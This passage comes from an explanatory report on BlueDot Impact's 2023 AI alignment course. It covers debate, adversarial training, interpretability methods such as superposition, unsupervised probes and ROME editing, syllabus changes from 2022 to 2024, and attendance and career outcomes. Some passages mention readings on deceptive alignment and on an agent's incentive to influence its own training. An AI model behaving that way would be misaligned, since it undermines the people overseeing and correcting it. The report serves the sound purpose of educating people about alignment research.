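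Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem and thought it might also limit iterated amplification. An expert's judgement may rest on years of experience that the expert can't break down into steps a layperson could check. This challenges the assumption behind unit 4 more seriously than the errors in the book summaries do, because a more capable model wouldn't necessarily help.

Researchers have since combined the two approaches in recursive debate, where debaters break a problem into simpler ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute considers this promising but notes that existing versions are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a new version in 2025 to avoid them, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues this theoretical work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how debate could form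 part of a structured argument that an AI system is safe. Even if a theorem shows that a set of debate rules is sound for idealised debaters, experiments are needed to test whether people and AI systems do well under those rules.

### Adversarial training

The rest of unit 5 covered finding inputs that make a model misbehave, so that developers can train it to handle them better. Researchers had often looked for small changes to familiar inputs, such as a slightly altered photograph, but unrestricted adversarial training allows any input, including ones unlike the training examples. One assigned reading used a language model to write test questions without access to the tested model's inner workings, and another used such access to construct misleading images.

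BlueDot told participants that the approach assumes an adversary can produce realistic inputs even for complex tasks. If a model would misbehave only in a situation that the adversary can't imitate convincingly, the training may never elicit that behaviour.

### Circuits and superposition

Unit 6 turned from judging a model's outputs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside the network. Its first reading was an essay on reverse-engineering networks that recognise images. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims:

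- Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture, and corresponds to a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally).
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand. A circuit might, for example, combine several curve detectors into a circle detector.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

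Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and said they had studied only a small part of one vision model. The essay offers detailed examples and a research programme, but its third claim in particular needed evidence from many more networks.

Features would be easiest to find if each neuron represented one of them, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a possible reason. A network may store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which they called superposition. Their toy model squeezes a list of features, x, into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

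x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W compresses the list, Wᵀ expands it again, b shifts each result up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one case the model had five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

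The formula shows why this works. In a regular pentagon with arrows of length one, turning on a single feature gives a reading of 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative b can remove the small positive ones. Features can still interfere when two are on together, but that is rare if most features are usually off.

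Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition unambiguously in small artificial networks but said it was "very unclear" how far the results apply to real ones. Their toy model has remained useful partly because researchers know what a correct explanation of it looks like, which they don't for a large language model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a method for splitting a network's weights into simple mechanisms and tests it on the toy model, which should have one mechanism per feature.

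### Probes and factual editing

The second half of unit 6 covered ways to search a network for concepts that people already understand. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. The probe finds only a correlation, though, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

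The next entry has the wrong title. BlueDot Impact lists it as a blog post on discovering language model behaviours with model-written evaluations, but describes a way to find out whether a model believes a statement, using a probe trained without true-or-false labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) presents that method, and BlueDot names Burns and colleagues elsewhere on the page.

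Burns and colleagues turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. A probe reads the model's activations for each and estimates the probabilities that they are true, p⁺ and p⁻. Since exactly one should be true, training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from assigning 50% every time. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a second term of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method needs no labels, which makes it attractive for questions that people can't answer.

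But properties other than truth may also fit the formula. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method removes the most obvious difference between the statements, the wording of yes and no, and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is the model's knowledge. That difference may be something else, so the method doesn't justify calling the result a belief.

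Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, went beyond reading information and changed it. They first scored parts of GPT models by how much each contributed to recalling a fact, and traced the facts mainly to feed-forward modules in the middle layers. Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in such a module as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model recalls about it. It adds a small change Δ so that

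(W + Δ)k ≈ v

for a new value v. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of language model, gives the example of making Emmanuel Macron the president of England.

A good edit should also work when the question is reworded, and should leave similar facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues tested this with 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J, and ROME did well on both tests. Ordinary fine-tuning changed every targeted fact in GPT-J, but the model then gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of questions about related subjects. The ROME results are stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because changing the weights changed the model's answers. BlueDot suggested that such editing might help directly with alignment. But Meng and colleagues edited single facts about named subjects, and a goal may not be stored in one place where it could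 be edited the same way.

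## How the 2023 version differed from 2022 and 2024, and what the results show

The 2023 syllabus followed a 2022 reading list that Ngo kept in one long document and preceded a 2024 course that BlueDot rebuilt around exercises and group activities. The table compares the weekly topics in Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* for 2022, BlueDot Impact's archived syllabus for 2023, and its *Template Session Plan* (2024) for the March 2024 round.

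| Week | 2022 | 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction to machine learning (optional) | Introduction to machine learning | Icebreaker |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence | AI and the years ahead |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence | What is AI safety? |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Goal misgeneralisation | Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback |
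| 4 | Learning from humans | Task decomposition for scalable oversight | Scalable oversight |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for better supervision | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight | Mechanistic interpretability |
| 6 | Interpretability | Interpretability | Technical governance approaches |
| 7 | Agent foundations, governance and careers | Governance | Contributing to AI alignment |
| 8 | Project presentations, four weeks later | Agent foundations (alternative to governance) | Rapidly testing your project |
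| 9 | | Careers and projects | Developing your project |
| 10 | | | Further developing your project |
| 11 | | | Building in public |

In the archived copy of his document, Ngo invited people to apply for the February 2023 round, so the copy shows the syllabus as it stood at the end of 2022. People who applied that January may have read a slightly different version.

### From 2022 to 2023

Ngo had covered reward misspecification, goal misgeneralisation and instrumental convergence in a single week with four core readings. The 2023 version gave them two units and used much of the extra space for RLHF. In 2022, participants reached RLHF two weeks after reward misspecification, in a week that also covered imitation learning, AI-written critiques and red-teaming (here, using one model to find inputs that make another misbehave). The 2023 version moved RLHF to unit 2, so participants read about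 reward misspecification, RLHF as a remedy and RLHF's failures together. It moved critiques and red-teaming to unit 5, and units 2 to 8 no longer included the introductory lecture on imitation learning.

Some of the new core readings were also more demanding. The theorem by Turner and colleagues replaced a chapter from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the reading on instrumental convergence, and BlueDot Impact now suggested the chapter only to less technical readers.

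The 2023 course also dropped the separate 2022 week on threat models, which are accounts of how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. *What failure looks like* went into units 2 and 3, and Steinhardt's essay on deceptive alignment went into unit 3. Christiano's overview of the field now opened unit 4. Units 2 to 8 left out a reading on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster. However, BlueDot Impact kept an optional essay by Christiano in unit 3, which argued that progress would speed up continuously instead of in one sharp jump.

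Ngo had taught iterated amplification and debate in the same week. In 2023, unit 4 covered only amplification, with the sandwiching experiment as a new core reading, and debate moved to unit 5 with critiques and red-teaming. Grouping those three makes sense because they all use one model to expose another's mistakes. To make room, BlueDot Impact moved an explanation of factored cognition (splitting a hard question into smaller ones) and Barnes and Christiano's post on obfuscated arguments from core to optional reading.

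Moving a reading to the optional list may have meant that hardly anyone read it. Jones (2024) reported in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that optional readings rarely had more than 20 readers, though he said some people may not have ticked off what they read. If participants in 2023 behaved similarly, most of them read the case for debate but not the most serious objection to it.

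In the interpretability unit, BlueDot Impact moved the superposition paper and the paper on Burns and colleagues' method from optional to core reading, and added a paper on linear probes. The superposition paper also stayed on the optional list. Two core readings from 2022 became optional, one on visualizing what individual neurons respond to and one on how the game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess concepts. BlueDot Impact still recommended both to less technical readers.

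In 2022, governance and agent foundations shared a week with careers advice, which left time for only two or three readings on each. As alternatives in 2023, governance had six core readings and agent foundations had seven. BlueDot Impact's *Governance (Alignment 23)* kept Allan Dafoe's overview from the year before and added more practical material, including an argument that governments should monitor AI development, a list of tools the US government could use to regulate it, and a plan for checking large training runs by monitoring the computing power they use. BlueDot described most of the readings as being about strategy instead of specific policies, much as Ngo had in 2022, but the description fitted the 2023 readings less well.

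Agent foundations starts from the ways standard theories of machine learning fail for agents in the real world. BlueDot Impact's *Agent foundations* uses the example of AIXI, an idealised agent that simulates every possible sequence of actions in every possible environment. No computer could run AIXI, and the theory treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on. A real AI system would be part of that world, and would have to make decisions while unsure of some mathematical facts. One reading presented an idealised way to reason under this uncertainty, and another used causal diagrams to show when an agent has an incentive to influence its own training. The unit seems to have been unfinished, since BlueDot's introduction still lists more content as "yet to be confirmed".

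Each 2023 unit, at least in the archived version, also lists learning objectives, where Ngo's document had only exercises, notes and discussion prompts. Some would be easy to test, such as the agent foundations unit's objective that participants be able to define AIXI and explain why no computer could run it. Others, like "Understand the debate framework", give a participant no way to tell whether they have succeeded.

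### From 2023 to March 2024

The redesigned course spent less time on why AI might go wrong and more on what people were doing about it. Session 2 covered most of the material from the 2023 units on reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, and a single session on scalable oversight replaced units 4 and 5. A separate session covered RLHF and training in which an AI model supplies some of the feedback. Every cohort now studied governance, in a more technical form.

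BlueDot Impact said it had based the redesign on the science of learning, and this is clearest in the discussion sessions. In session 1, participants imagined that a secretive company was about to release an AI that could do many remote jobs, and that they had 24 hours to act. In session 2, they voted on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". They then taught each other, without notes, about cases of misalignment they had researched beforehand.

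Jones found that participants particularly liked teaching each other, but that the votes worked less well because people agreed too much. He tried other statements during the week and still wanted more controversial ones. Two participants in the 2023 forum thread had asked for more argument on both sides, and the redesign evidently hadn't solved that problem. But people who apply for an AI safety course are likely to agree on a lot before they start.

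Session 2 was also the weakest part of the next round. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that it was the only session whose readings averaged 4 out of 5 or lower. Some facilitators thought the course wasn't clear enough about its focus on catastrophic risks, and Jones blamed session 2 in particular. The 2023 version had given these topics two weeks, with an essay about catastrophe in each. BlueDot may have put too much into one session, though Jones didn't say so.

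BlueDot removed agent foundations from the course entirely. One Effective Altruism Forum user gave this as a reason to create a separate course on conceptual alignment, but called the decision "quite a reasonable" one. The user thought that this kind of theory is less pressing if advanced AI may arrive soon, and that many beginners would wonder why they were studying it. A BlueDot co-founder replied with advice on designing the new course but didn't discuss the decision.

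BlueDot Impact gave a very general reason for leaving agent foundations out of the 2024 course, writing that eight part-time weeks can't cover everything. Its guide to the missing topics, which also lists inverse reinforcement learning, calls agent foundations "in some ways" the basic science of alignment and acknowledges that future AI may not be built like the neural networks the course concentrated on. Both points are better reasons for teaching the subject than for dropping it. But the change from 2023 was smaller than it looks, because only cohorts that skipped governance had studied agent foundations that year.

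### The new project phase

Ngo's 2022 document already contained a project brief. He asked for at least 10 hours' work over four weeks and an informal presentation to the cohort at the end. Participants could build technical skills, explain existing work, or explore something new, such as searching for unknown behaviour in GPT-3. A career plan was just one of his suggestions.

The March 2024 round was far more prescriptive than the loosely organised 2023 project phase. Participants chose an idea before session 7 and quickly tested its feasibility before session 8. Jones told them to write down one primary deliverable and ask whether it could be simpler. For example, someone studying whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one might begin with two models and one task, and add more only once that worked. He wanted a minimal working version by week 10 and strongly discouraged major changes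 in direction after session 9. Participants had to produce something public, such as a blog post or video, and BlueDot awarded prizes for the best projects.

Jones gave these instructions because some earlier participants had spent most of their time planning. In March, BlueDot made the mistake of moving people into new cohorts with others doing similar projects. Several facilitators told Jones that this broke up groups that had bonded. Attendance fell from 74% at session 7 to 54% at session 8.

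After reviewing the March round, BlueDot Impact (2024) kept the cohorts together for June and added a session on robustness, unlearning and control. It could now show participants good examples from March, and it gave them templates for their proposals and write-ups. BlueDot has since separated projects from teaching. Its current course takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks, and people can apply for a Project Sprint afterwards (BlueDot Impact, *Technical AI Safety*).

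### Attendance and projects

The two retrospectives by Jones allow a rough comparison of three rounds.

| Share of participants who... | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last learning session | 44% (estimate) | 74% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted a project rated high quality | no figure | 15% | 28% |

Judges rated 42% of submitted projects high quality in March and 56% in June. Only 39% of participants attended the last project session in March, although some met their facilitator individually instead. Jones later gave attendance for the March learning phase as 71% instead of 74%. In June, attendance in that phase was slightly lower than both figures, and he tentatively attributed the drop to the extra week.

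The 2023 attendance figure of 44% is the least reliable, because BlueDot wasn't tracking attendance at the time. Jones called it a "best estimate". A BlueDot co-founder separately said that close to 80% of participants completed the course, meaning they attended all eight discussions, but this figure was from memory and not specific to 2023. Even so, the gap between the two figures shows how little BlueDot knew about attendance before it started tracking it.

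The rise in project submissions from 17% to 50% is large, but better teaching isn't the only possible cause. BlueDot's announcement for the 2023 round didn't require a finished product, so a participant could have spent four useful weeks on a career plan and submitted nothing. The participants may also have differed, since BlueDot relied on word of mouth at the start of 2023 and was paying for advertisements by 2024. The improvement between March and June is easier to interpret because both rounds asked for a public product and the organisers made specific changes between them. Jones thought those changes probably explained the better attendance in the project phase, but wasn't certain which ones had helped.

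The quality ratings are weaker evidence. In March, BlueDot staff, facilitators and other contacts judged the projects. In June, BlueDot recruited judges through a public advertisement, gave them a short test and had them score projects against a rubric. It had also publicised the criteria more prominently to participants. Projects may have improved, or participants may have become better at giving judges what they wanted, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

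Jones compared the March attendance with completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses. This makes BlueDot look too good, because many online courses let anyone enrol, while BlueDot selected its participants and put them in small groups that expected them each week. University tutorials, his other comparison, are more like the BlueDot course and have attendance of roughly 30% to 60%. By that standard, 44% in 2023 was ordinary and 74% was very good.

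These numbers also don't measure what people learned. Jones thought the June participants had picked up knowledge of the field very well, judging by interviews, exercises and projects. He rated the course "okay, but not excellent" at giving them motivation and skills, and said most people's sense of what makes a good research idea had gone from poor to okay.

### What happened to the 2022 participants

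BlueDot's main evidence about participants' careers comes from the 2022 round, which its founders ran before they set up the organisation. They received 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of £440 per student. BlueDot estimated from the application forms that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. It later searched for LinkedIn profiles and personal websites, surveyed the participants in January 2024, and found 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot reported this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

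BlueDot divided the increase of 105 people into two groups. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, because they had other plans or hadn't made any. BlueDot believed most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot credited the course with helping them find suitable roles sooner and do better in them.

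The count is good evidence that many participants ended up in the field, but much weaker evidence that the course put them there, because BlueDot had no comparison group. People who apply for a course on AI safety are unusually likely to enter the field anyway, as the plans of the 85 show. The field was also changing. ChatGPT came out between the applications and the survey, and BlueDot said that graduates now had far more opportunities.

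BlueDot could have roughly compared participants with the 108 applicants who didn't receive an offer. Those applicants would probably have done somewhat worse even if the course had no effect, since BlueDot had presumably picked the people it thought most promising. But if a similar share of them had moved into AI safety, the course would look much less important. The fairest comparison would have been with people just below the cut-off.

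The 20 people who changed direction, about 6% of the 342, are therefore the most informative part of the study. If the £440 covers everyone who received an offer, the round cost about £150,000, or roughly £7,500 for each of the 20. That would be cheap if the course changed their careers, but the evidence that it did is BlueDot's reading of their application forms and survey answers. Someone with no career plan who signs up for months of reading about AI alignment may already have been leaning that way. The course may also have done more for some of the 85 than speed them up, since many people who want to enter a field never manage it.

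Jones, of BlueDot, wrote that even perfect information about graduates' impact wouldn't show how much the organisation had contributed to it, and that the effects take time to appear. He used attendance, ratings and project submissions as substitutes. The co-founder who recalled the 80% completion rate also pointed out that people take such courses because they are already interested, so organisers can't know what they would have done without the course.

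The design of the 2022 course is another reason not to treat the 37% as a measure of teaching quality. BlueDot described that course as a static list of readings with a few open-ended discussion prompts, and didn't know who was attending. If so many people changed careers after a course like that, either good readings and a discussion group are enough to produce that result, or much of it came from who applied. BlueDot expected its improved courses to have more impact, but better attendance doesn't show that they do.

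Neither BlueDot's retrospectives nor its report on 2023 includes a count of how many participants in the 2023 alignment round went on to work in the field. The 2022 result is only a loose guide to how they fared. Both rounds used a syllabus by Ngo and recruited from much the same community, but the 2023 round started after ChatGPT had made AI a mainstream subject, when more participants might have entered the field without a course.
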